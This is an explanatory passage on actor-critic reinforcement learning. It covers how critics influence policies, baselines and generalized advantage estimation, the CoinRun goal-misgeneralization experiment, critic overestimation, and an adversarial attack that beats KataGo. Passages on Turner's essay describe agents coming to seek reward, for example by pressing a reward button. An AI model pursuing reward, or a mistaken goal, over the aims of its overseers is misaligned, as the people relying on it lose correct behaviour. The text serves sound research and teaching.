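The temperature α determines how random the policy should be. At α = 1, this is the formula under which the agent in the worked example waited about 29 per cent of the time in A. At α = 0.1, the target is to wait there about once in 8,000 steps. (In the full algorithm, the critic's estimates also include some credit for acting unpredictably.)

For a robot, the algorithm calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action were slightly different, and shifts the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. If the critic's estimate is 5 for bending a knee by 30 degrees and 5.2 for bending it by 31, the policy moves toward 31, even if the robot has never tried that angle in that situation. Reward does not appear in the policy's objective, so it affects the policy only through the critic. If the critic overrates an action, the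 policy will learn to take it. To reduce this problem, Haarnoja and colleagues train two critics and use the lower estimate.

Yet the agent doesn't consult either critic when it acts. In one experiment, Haarnoja and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk. A workstation trained the critics and used them to train the policy. It regularly sent the latest policy to the robot, which used it to walk and collect more data. After about two hours of training on flat ground, the robot could also climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and walk down steps.

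### Adjusting the policy's updates

The critic in PPO has a smaller role. It estimates V, which doesn't rank the actions available in a state, and it only helps estimate advantages. The rewards the agent collected go directly into the policy's update. Once training ends, the policy can run without the critic.

| Design | How the agent chooses an action | What the critic does for the policy in training | Does the agent consult the critic when it acts? |
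|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Takes the action with the highest Q estimate | Nothing, as there is no separate policy | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Searches ahead and favours the moves it tried most | Guides the searches that the policy learns from | Yes |
| Soft actor-critic | Samples from the policy | Provides the scores that the policy learns to climb | No |
| PPO | Samples from the policy | Helps to estimate advantages | No |

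### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

When a critic serves only as a baseline, which is its most limited role, even a very inaccurate estimate doesn't change the average direction of policy updates.

Suppose the agent in the worked example waits half the time in A and always advances from B. Its average return from A is then 9 if it advances and about 7.36 if it waits, and V(A) is about 8.18. After each action, a simple policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to:

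(return − b(s)) × ∇log π(a|s)

Here b(s) is the baseline, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the action more likely. Let the policy have a single parameter that makes advancing more likely as it increases. If it does so through the usual S-shaped logistic function, then ∇log π is +0.5 for advancing and −0.5 for waiting when the two are equally likely. Using each action's average return, three different baselines give these updates:

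| Baseline in A | Update after advancing | Update after waiting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −3.68 | 0.41 |
| 8.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 100 | −45.5 | 46.32 | 0.41 |

The average is positive in every row, so the policy learns to advance. To see why this always works, consider only the part of the average update that comes from the baseline. Leaving out its minus sign, this is:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

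The first step uses π × ∇log π = ∇π and moves b(s) outside the sum because b(s) is the same for every action. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is 0.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which the baseline can also depend on earlier states and actions, but not on the action it is used to judge. If the algorithm subtracted 10 after advancing and nothing after waiting, the average update in the example would be −2.09, and the policy would learn to wait.

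The baseline affects how noisy learning is. With a baseline of 100, single updates are about 46 in either direction but average only 0.41, so the agent would need a huge number of attempts to learn anything. An accurate critic makes learning much faster, but a baseline can also be computed without one. GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as its baseline.

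### How the critic's errors reach the policy

Most agents don't use the critic as a pure baseline. Waiting for the full return makes updates noisy, so the algorithm can count a few real rewards and let the critic estimate the rest. With two real rewards, the advantage estimate is:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s″) − V(s)

where s″ is the state two steps later. The final term, V(s), is a baseline and does no harm on average. But V(s″) depends on where the action led, so an error there can make one action look better than another.

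PPO uses generalized advantage estimation, which averages advantage estimates that use one real reward, two real rewards and so on, with weights of 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. This average equals the sum of TD errors that PPO uses. At λ = 0.95, the estimate with one real reward gets 5 per cent of the weight, and those with more than 20 real rewards together get about 36 per cent. At λ = 1, the algorithm uses the whole return and the critic is only a baseline. Schulman and colleagues show that the policy's average update is then correct however inaccurate the critic is. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors can bias the average update.

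Suppose the critic gives A an estimate of 15 instead of 8.18, while its estimate of 10 for B is correct. The agent still waits half the time in A:

| λ | Estimated advantage of advancing | Estimated advantage of waiting, on average | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −1.5 | −1.13 |
| 0.5 | −6 | −3.68 | −0.58 |
| 0.95 | −6 | −7.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 | −6 | −7.64 | 0.41 |

At λ = 0, the estimate for advancing is 0.9 × 10 − 15 = −6, and for waiting it is 0.9 × 15 − 15 = −1.5. Both actions look worse than expected, but waiting looks less bad because it leads back to A, which the critic overrates. The policy therefore learns to wait and adopts the critic's mistaken preference for A. At λ = 0.95, it still learns to advance, though the push toward advancing is about a third weaker than it should be. The policy adopts the critic's preference only if λ is below about 0.83.

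Schulman and colleagues point out that generalized advantage estimation is equivalent to shaping the rewards with the critic's estimates as the potential, then discounting them by γλ instead of γ. Shaping is harmless when its discount factor matches the one the agent uses to add up rewards. At λ = 1 the two discount factors match, and the potentials cancel. When λ is lower, the potentials don't cancel completely, so part of the critic's estimates in effect becomes an extra reward.

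In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. Relying on the critic after a single step led to too much bias and poor results. For a two-legged robot learning to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 worked about equally well. So at the best settings, the critic's errors had some influence on the policy, but probably not much.

### Exceptions in practice

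Even at λ = 1, PPO's critic is usually more than a baseline. When a recording stops early, PPO uses the critic's estimate for the last state in place of the missing rewards. That estimate can depend on the agent's earlier actions, so errors in it can bias the policy. With γ = 0.99, an error in the last estimate is discounted to 90 per cent of its size for an action ten steps earlier and to 37 per cent for one 100 steps earlier.

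The baseline also affects clipping, PPO's limit on changes to an action's probability. Clipping limits increases in the probability when the action's advantage is positive and limits decreases when it is negative, and the baseline helps determine the advantage's sign. With a baseline of 8.18 in A, advancing has a positive advantage and waiting has a negative one, but with a baseline of 100 both are negative. Schulman and colleagues note in their PPO paper that clipping makes no difference to the first small change in the policy. It matters in later passes over the same data, when the new policy has moved away from the old one.

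Many implementations also normalise the advantages in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the critic badly misjudges a few states, the resulting extreme advantages increase the standard deviation, so every other action in the batch has less influence on the policy update. If the policy and the critic share a network, training the critic also changes features that the policy uses.

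### When a policy inherits the critic's preferences

A DQN agent takes the action its critic rates highest, except when it explores. A policy trained with soft actor-critic should roughly match its critic's preferences among actions, at least in situations like those in its training. AlphaZero's policy head should also learn preferences from the value head, because it learns from searches that the value head guided.

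A PPO policy learns a mistaken preference from its critic only when three conditions hold. First, the critic has to overrate the states that follow one action by more than it overrates the states that follow the alternatives. Second, the algorithm has to rely on those estimates, which it does when λ is well below 1 or the recordings are short. Third, the mistake has to last, but in the example the experience that misleads the policy also lowers the critic's estimate for A.

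A PPO agent's policy and critic usually favour the same things because they learn from the same rewards, so their agreement is little evidence that the critic controls the policy. Nothing keeps them in agreement after training, and experiments with the game CoinRun have tested both in unfamiliar levels.

### Does Turner's argument about reward apply to critics?

A critic could influence an agent's behaviour without the agent aiming at high estimates, just as reward could shape an agent that doesn't aim at reward. Alex Turner defended this view of reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay mainly about policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

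In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI to put trash in a can, pressing a button that delivers reward when it does. Each press strengthens whatever in the AI led it to put the trash away, such as a habit of grabbing trash when it sees some. The AI may later work out that it would get reward if it pressed the button. But knowing this doesn't motivate it to press the button, because its training has strengthened habits of dealing with trash, not of seeking reward. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and the AI would then put away less trash.

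This argument extends easily to the critic in PPO. PPO uses the advantage to update the policy, so a reward that the critic fully predicted leaves the policy unchanged. The critic therefore helps determine which habits the agent acquires. But the policy doesn't use the critic when it acts, and there is no more reason to expect it to aim at high estimates than at reward.

The argument is less convincing for a DQN, which chooses the action with the highest predicted return. The LessWrong forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's essay describes value iteration, which uses bootstrapping to spread a large reward backward to distant states. If the largest reward came from a drug on the other side of the world, the agent would eventually travel there.

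Turner replies that such guarantees apply only if the agent tries everything, and a real-world agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. This is a good reply for people and cautious robots, but it works less well for a DQN, which explores by acting at random. If the reward button were within reach, the agent would probably press it by accident eventually. Its estimate for pressing would rise, and the higher estimate would lead it to press again. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can understand what pressing it would do, but an ordinary DQN doesn't model the consequences of its actions and would never reach that point.

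Part of Turner's argument still applies to a DQN that has never pressed the button. Its critic has learned that trash in the can comes before reward, and may give pressing the button a very low estimate. The critic predicts reward, but its predictions depend on whatever accompanied reward in training, so an agent that uses them to choose actions tries to put trash in cans. Turner expects something similar of programs that search ahead and score positions with a neural network, and thinks the key factor is probably how much of the agent's computation is search.

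In a later essay, TurnTrout still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce agents that mainly pursue reward, but considers such agents more likely than in 2022. One reason is that language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about getting reward. This could happen whether or not the training algorithm has a critic.

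### Evaluation and motivation

The philosopher Patrick Butlin also thinks it matters what an agent does with an estimate while it acts. He spoke at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* on 1 May 2026. In the talk, Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what an AI system would need, apart from consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad. He proposes three conditions for the internal state involved:

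- It picks out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object.
- It motivates behaviour that treats this thing as good or bad, such as continuing an action or avoiding a situation. It can do so at once or through learning.
- It feeds into further thinking instead of causing an action directly. Butlin marks this condition with a question mark.

The second condition excludes mere habit. If past conditioning makes a person turn left at a junction, that alone doesn't mean they treat the junction as good or bad.

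According to Butlin, AlphaGo's value network is a candidate for producing such states. During play, without any reward or learning, it evaluates possible future positions, and its estimates make AlphaGo more or less likely to choose the moves that lead there. A DQN's outputs are "more like feelings of motivation", because they come at the end of evaluating actions and don't feed into further thinking.

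The line between the two is not very sharp. Imagine a program that uses a value network to score the position after each legal move, then only compares the scores and plays the move with the best one. An engineer could train a DQN to output the same scores directly, and the two programs would always make the same moves. If only the first program evaluates anything, the difference depends on how the engineer divided up the calculation. Butlin's earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), gives a better reason to separate AlphaGo from a DQN. Butlin argues there that systems which use a model to search ahead can act for reasons, while other reinforcement learners have only a minimal form of agency.

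Butlin's verdict on DQNs doesn't count against the view that an agent's values lie in its critic. Being motivated to get something is closer to wanting it than to enjoying it, so a DQN's outputs could still be desires even if they aren't experiences of anything as good.

It is harder to say whether PPO's critic meets Butlin's conditions. During training, its estimates influence which actions the agent learns to repeat, and Butlin allows that motivation can work through learning. But he also argues that when a simple network gets a reward only after it has processed an input, the reward can't be part of an experience of that input, because it changes only how the network handles later inputs. The critic's estimates likewise affect PPO's policy only through later updates.

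## What happens when critic and policy favour different things?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a PPO agent whose policy and critic favoured different things. The agent had learned to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. In altered levels, its policy kept moving it right, while its critic gave the highest estimates to places next to a wall.

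### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have lost its abilities instead. Langosco and colleagues presented CoinRun and several maze tasks as the first experimental demonstrations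 of goal misgeneralization.

In training, the agent reached the coin and the end of the level at the same moment, so the reward was consistent with either goal. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it.

To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which parts of the image most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although this method couldn't rule out some effect from the coin.

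The policy and the critic might both have been tuned to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was going right or going to the wall by building levels with an end wall it could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the policy had followed the critic's estimates, the agent would have stopped there or gone back.

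As with state B in the worked example, the critic's high estimate at the wall doesn't show that the agent valued being there for its own sake. An agent at the wall had survived all the level's dangers and was about to get the coin. The discount factor was 0.999, so a guaranteed reward of 10 would be worth about 9.7 from 35 steps away, and discounting explains little of the rise in the estimate. Estimates earlier in the level were probably lower mainly because the agent might still die.

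### How one reward can teach two different things

The policy and the critic had different tasks. Moving right was nearly always good in the training levels, so a policy could do well by doing that and avoiding obstacles, without tracking the distance to the coin. The critic had to output different numbers at different points in a level. A rule like "right is good" would not have helped with that, but the end wall could, because it was a reliable sign that reward was close.

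*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this difference with two levels of a similar game, Ninja. Both levels open with essentially the same scene against different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. A PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so the correct value estimates differ although the correct action is the same. To predict the different values, the critic has to rely on something like the background colour, which is irrelevant to what the agent should do.

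Their agent had trained on only 200 levels and seems to have memorised the length of each. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, which makes memorising much less useful, so its critic needed a cue that worked in every level, such as the end wall.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) makes the same point with an imaginary assembly line. An agent accepts or rejects parts, gets more reward for correct decisions, and has to stop if it accepts a defective part. The policy only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but the critic has to predict the return, which depends on how many parts are left. If the network recorded only what the critic needed, the policy couldn't tell good parts from defective ones, and its best option would be to reject everything.

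They tested this idea on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They gave PPO's policy and critic separate networks and compared each with a network shared by both. Compared with the shared network, the critic's own network carried 35 per cent more information about which training level the agent was in, while the policy's carried 20 per cent less. The policy's network carried 23 per cent more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48 per cent less. Two other actor-critic algorithms showed the same kind of specialisation.

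This is good evidence that policies and critics need different information, but it doesn't fully explain the CoinRun result. There, the policy and the critic shared the network that processed the image and differed only in the layers on top, so both had access to the same features but came to depend on different ones. Sharing may even have harmed the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the critic's error dominates training, the shared features can become good for predicting returns but poor for choosing actions.

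Training also put no pressure on either part to change. Every successful episode ended at the coin, so the agent never saw what lay beyond the wall, and moving right at the wall never turned out badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that a wrong goal can survive even when a few training levels separate it from the right one. For example, if returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of levels have the coin somewhere other than the end, an agent that always runs to the end will have an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within that margin, it may never correct the mistake. The proof shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in 2 per cent of levels made a large difference.

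### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the agent's behaviour in CoinRun with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and averaged the results of 10 training runs. When the coin was in the middle of a level, the agents typically ignored it and ran to the end. They earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they picked up coins only by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

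In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the original way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. The trained agent's small lead may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against a solid end wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. An agent would do this whether it wanted to go right or to be at the wall, which is why the permeable wall was a useful test.

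Neither study compared the critic with the policy, and no one seems to have repeated the permeable-wall test. The CoinRun evidence that critic and policy favour different things is therefore limited to one game, one training algorithm and an agent that didn't use its critic to choose actions.

Policy and critic can also disagree in AlphaZero, which does use its critic to choose moves. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero learned to play perfectly, but in many positions its policy head picked a winning move while its value head predicted a loss, sometimes very confidently. The largest errors were in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. Training pushes each head to be accurate but doesn't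 require the two to agree, and the search can hide their disagreement by finding good moves anyway.

Grupen and colleagues had AlphaZero sometimes choose its training moves from the value head's estimates alone. Together with extra training on rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped positions, this cut the disagreement between its policy and value head by up to 76 per cent. A policy and a critic may come to disagree more easily when the agent's actions never depend directly on the critic's estimates.

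### Four readings of the disagreement

The CoinRun result fits at least four accounts of what the agent wants. These accounts lead to different predictions about how the agent would learn if engineers turned learning back on and let it play many levels with permeable end walls and randomly placed coins.

| Reading | Prediction if learning resumed |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to go right, and its critic is idle | It would keep running through the wall until it learned to go for coins. A different critic might change how fast it learned, but not what it favoured along the way. |
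| The agent wants the wall, and its policy fails it | It would first learn to stop at the wall or return to it. |
| The agent has two conflicting sets of values | It would waver near the wall, and traces of both preferences would remain after it had learned to collect coins. |
| The agent has no values definite enough to name | What it favoured next would depend on accidents of training, so similar agents would go different ways. |

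The agent would eventually learn to collect coins under any of the four readings, so the early stages of learning would be the most informative. No one seems to have run this experiment, but PPO's update rule suggests how it would begin.

Suppose the critic outputs 10 at the wall and 6 just beyond it. If the agent walks through and finds no coin, the TD error is 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 10, or about −4, and PPO makes that move less likely. If the agent steps back to the wall, the error is 0 + 0.999 × 10 − 6, or about +4, and PPO makes that move more likely. The policy would start to favour the wall, as the critic does, even though neither move brought any reward.

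This preference probably wouldn't last. Each step spent waiting at the wall produces an error of 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01, so the critic's estimate would fall slowly at first, then further as episodes ended without a coin. The agent would also reach some coins by accident, and those rewards would reinforce the actions that led to them.

### Does the agent want to go right?

The first reading is the simplest for an agent that has stopped learning. The critic plays no part in its choices, and "go right" correctly predicts what it did at the permeable wall all 114 times. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention to CoinRun agents. If an agent is acting to bring about an outcome, it should stop working toward that outcome once it is guaranteed. The original agent carries on to the end of the level even when the coin is placed directly in front of it, so getting the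 coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, so it passes the test.

The test shows that the agent wasn't after the coin, but it doesn't settle whether the agent *wants* to go right or merely tends to. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, even if it has no inner representation of the goal and no desire for it. Langosco and colleagues use a stricter standard. They compare how probable an agent's path is for something pursuing a goal with how probable it is for something following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They calculated this only for artificial paths through a simple grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the wrong place and 0.07 for one that wandered at random.

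The critic is idle only while the agent isn't learning. In the calculation above, it begins to change the policy as soon as training resumes. Garcin and colleagues found a related effect in PPO agents whose policy and critic had separate networks, so the critic could influence the policy only through the advantage estimates. When they added a training objective to the critic alone, the agent usually changed where it went, and its observations came to contain more of the information that the objective favoured. This generally made performance worse.

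### Does its policy fail it?

On the second reading, the agent is like a person who judges it best to stay at home but goes out anyway, which philosophers call weakness of will. The calculation gives this reading some support, since the policy would at first shift towards what the critic favours. But PPO would make the same updates whatever the agent wanted, because they follow from the critic's numbers and the learning rule.

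Treating the critic's estimate as a judgement about what to do is also a problem, because this critic scores situations, not actions. To conclude that staying at the wall would be better, the agent would also have to predict that moving right would take it past the wall, and an ordinary PPO agent makes no such predictions. The estimate drops only after the agent has passed the wall.

Even if we count the critic's estimate as a judgement, it doesn't seem to be a judgement that the wall is valuable in itself. The critic would lower its estimate once the wall stopped leading to reward, so being at the wall, like being in state B, fails Schroeder's condition for an intrinsic desire. Sripada, who thinks the reward function sets an agent's ultimate aims, would presumably say that the agent wants the coin and that its policy and critic are both wrong about how to get it.

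### Does it have two sets of values?

A conflict of values usually shows in behaviour. A person torn between a party and an early night may hesitate, or leave the party halfway through. The CoinRun agent went through the wall every time, as we would expect if only one of the two preferences influenced its actions. The third reading fits AlphaZero better, because both of its heads help determine the move and the search resolves any disagreement between them.

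Further learning could create a real conflict in the CoinRun agent, because the critic would start pushing the policy back toward the wall. Old preferences might also survive this learning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent to find a different object. When later offered pairs of objects, the agents still showed preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second stage didn't reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

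If CoinRun agents learn in the same way, the habit of going right could be hard to unlearn. The agent starts at the far left, so it still has to go right to reach a coin placed anywhere else in the level. Further training would keep rewarding the habit and might slow learning about the coin. But Brown and Young measured preferences only from behaviour, so their results don't show whether a critic's old preferences persist too.

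Shah and colleagues describe an agent that never stopped learning. It got a reward for each tree it cut down, and new trees grew more slowly when few were left. As it became skilled at cutting, it usually destroyed the whole forest, and it got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When they changed the rules so that no tree could grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered. Reward can correct a bad habit only if the agent keeps encountering situations in which a better habit would bring more reward.

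### Does it have any definite values?

The fourth reading starts from the fact that several goals fitted the training levels equally well. Armstrong and colleagues built a system that analysed unlabelled images from the new levels and proposed two reward functions that fitted the original training, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person then chose between them, which supplied the information the training levels lacked. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels and went back for coins it had passed.

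Observers can also misidentify an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it seemed to follow colour more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined agents in the same kind of test and found that some appeared to prefer shape. That preference was clearly correlated with the agents' choices between a green line and a red line, which have the same shape. The apparent preference for shape came from the colour channel of the image that each agent used to detect its goal, and the study suggests that this channel may vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

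Brown and Young's results count against the strongest version of this reading. They gave every object a score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs set aside for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required the agents' choices to be so consistent. An agent can therefore have stable preferences even when we describe them badly.

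In CoinRun, "go right" is a fairly good description of what the policy favours, because Langosco and colleagues designed a test that could have proved it wrong and did not. The critic's preference is less clear. The critic might have been responding to the wall, to the place where the coin usually lay, or to the lack of any danger ahead, since all three occurred together in every training level.

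## How accurate are learned critics?

In the altered CoinRun levels, the critic gave high estimates to places next to a wall, even when no coin was there. We could call this a wrong prediction that a coin was near, or a liking for walls, which is not plainly a mistake.

Suppose the agent in the worked example always advances, but its critic outputs 15 for state A. Anyone can check this estimate by running the agent from A many times and averaging the returns. The average is 9, so the estimate is 6 too high, regardless of what the agent or its designer cares about.

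When the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it waits in B, its critic outputs 10 for waiting there and 0 for moving on to the goal. Both estimates are correct, even if the designer wanted the agent to reach the goal. We could call them mistaken only by judging them against the designer's aims instead of the rewards the agent gets. Judged by rewards, the CoinRun critic's high estimate at a wall with no coin was a forecasting error, whether or not it was also a preference.

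### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Some critics tend to overestimate values. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the highest-rated action in the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest-rated action is often one that the critic overrates.

Suppose the next state offers two actions, each really worth 10. The critic's estimate for each is off by 2, and is as likely to be too high as too low. There are four equally likely cases:

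| Estimate for first action | Estimate for second action | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

The estimates for each action average 10, which is correct, but the highest estimate averages 11. At γ = 0.9, the target for the action that leads to this state will average 9.9 instead of 9, and bootstrapping will pass the overestimate to earlier states.

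Overestimation usually gets worse with more actions. If all the actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest of m estimates is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that, whatever causes the errors, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)) when the actions are equally good and the errors in a state cancel out, where C is the average squared error. In the second row of the table, C is 4 and m is 2, so this minimum is 2, which equals the actual excess.

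Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, corrects this by training two critics on different experience. One critic picks the action and the other scores it. If their errors are independent, the second critic is as likely to underrate the chosen action as to overrate it, so the score in the example averages 10.

Another correction is to choose the action using one critic, then take the lower of the two critics' estimates of that action's value. In the example, this gives 9.5 on average, which is slightly too low. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced this method in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). They argued that underestimating is much better than overestimating, because a policy favors actions whose values are overestimated, which spreads the error, but avoids those whose values are underestimated.

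Taking the lower estimate also makes an agent look cautious. If both critics correctly score an action at 10, the lower score is 10. If each critic is instead off by 2 in a random direction, the lower score averages 9, so the agent will tend to prefer the action that its critics score accurately. Someone watching might think that the agent disliked risk, although nothing in its reward function penalises risk.

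### Measurements in games and control tasks

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the estimates of DQNs, the networks that choose Atari moves by their Q-values, with the returns the trained agents actually got. In the six games they plotted, the estimates ended up too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN, a modified version, uses an older copy of the network to score the action the current network picks. Its estimates were much closer to the true returns, and it scored much higher in several games.

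They also point out that overrating every action equally would not change the agent's choices. Errors change behaviour when they are uneven enough to give a worse action the higher estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same bias in an agent that, like soft actor-critic, trains a separate policy to choose actions its critic rates highly. In two tasks with simulated walking and hopping robots, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated the return in both tasks.

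These results are old, but the bias persists. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured it in 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN overestimates in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN uses an older copy of its network as a check, but that copy makes many of the same errors as the current one. Their method, which trains two critics that share most of a network, reduced overestimation in 42 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47.

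More accurate estimates didn't always lead to better play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two critics entirely separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the estimates were often too low. This version beat Double DQN by 23 per cent on a combined score, while the version with the shared network beat it by 31 per cent.

Critics that take the lower of two estimates still make large errors, by predicting returns that are too low. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests critics that predict a range of possible returns. In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, the main version's average prediction was 88 points too low. The middle 80 per cent of its predicted range should have contained 80 per cent of the actual returns, but it contained about 1 per cent. After correcting for the difference in averages, it contained 92 per cent, so the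 critic predicted the spread of returns much better than their average.

An agent may not need an estimate of each state's value. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) replaced PPO's critic with one that estimates only the difference in value between two states. The agent performed about as well as standard PPO across 49 Atari games.

Mistakes in ranking are more serious. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests PPO in a trading game whose best strategy is known from mathematics. Each action is a number between −100 and 100. The test compares two actions, one 10 above the policy's choice and one 10 below, and checks whether the critic gives the higher value to the one that does better in complete simulated games. In one version of the game, PPO played badly, plausibly because the critic ranked such actions poorly.

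### A poor critic that still helps

PPO's critic can do well at its training task and still estimate returns poorly. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, studied PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on simulated robots. In a walking task, the critic closely matched its training targets, even for experience it hadn't trained on, but its estimates of the true value function were off by about 50 per cent.

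This is possible because of bootstrapping. If the critic in the worked example outputs 5 for B instead of 10, its target for A at λ = 0 is 4.5. The critic can match that target exactly even though the true value is 9.

Even so, agents trained with the inaccurate critic as a baseline got almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without a baseline. A baseline doesn't have to be accurate to make learning less noisy. For the agent that waits half the time in A, the policy updates without a baseline were 4.5 and −3.68. A baseline of 4.09, half the correct value, shrinks them to about 2.45 and −1.64. Ilyas and colleagues found that a nearly exact value function would have reduced the noise much further.

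More recent work suggests that better critics would also produce better policies. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) report in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the true value often rises much faster during training than the critic's predictions. They gave a simple policy-gradient algorithm more critic updates in each round of training. This change alone let it match or outperform PPO on standard robot-control tasks, even without clipping or any other limit on how far the policy could change. They conclude that PPO succeeds more because of its extra critic updates than because of clipping.

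### Go programs that were sure they would win

A critic can be accurate in ordinary situations and badly wrong in rare ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo searches ahead using a policy head and a value head that estimates its chance of winning.

Researchers trained an attacking program against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured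 it.

The second attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. At 10 million visits per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet it lost to human amateurs.

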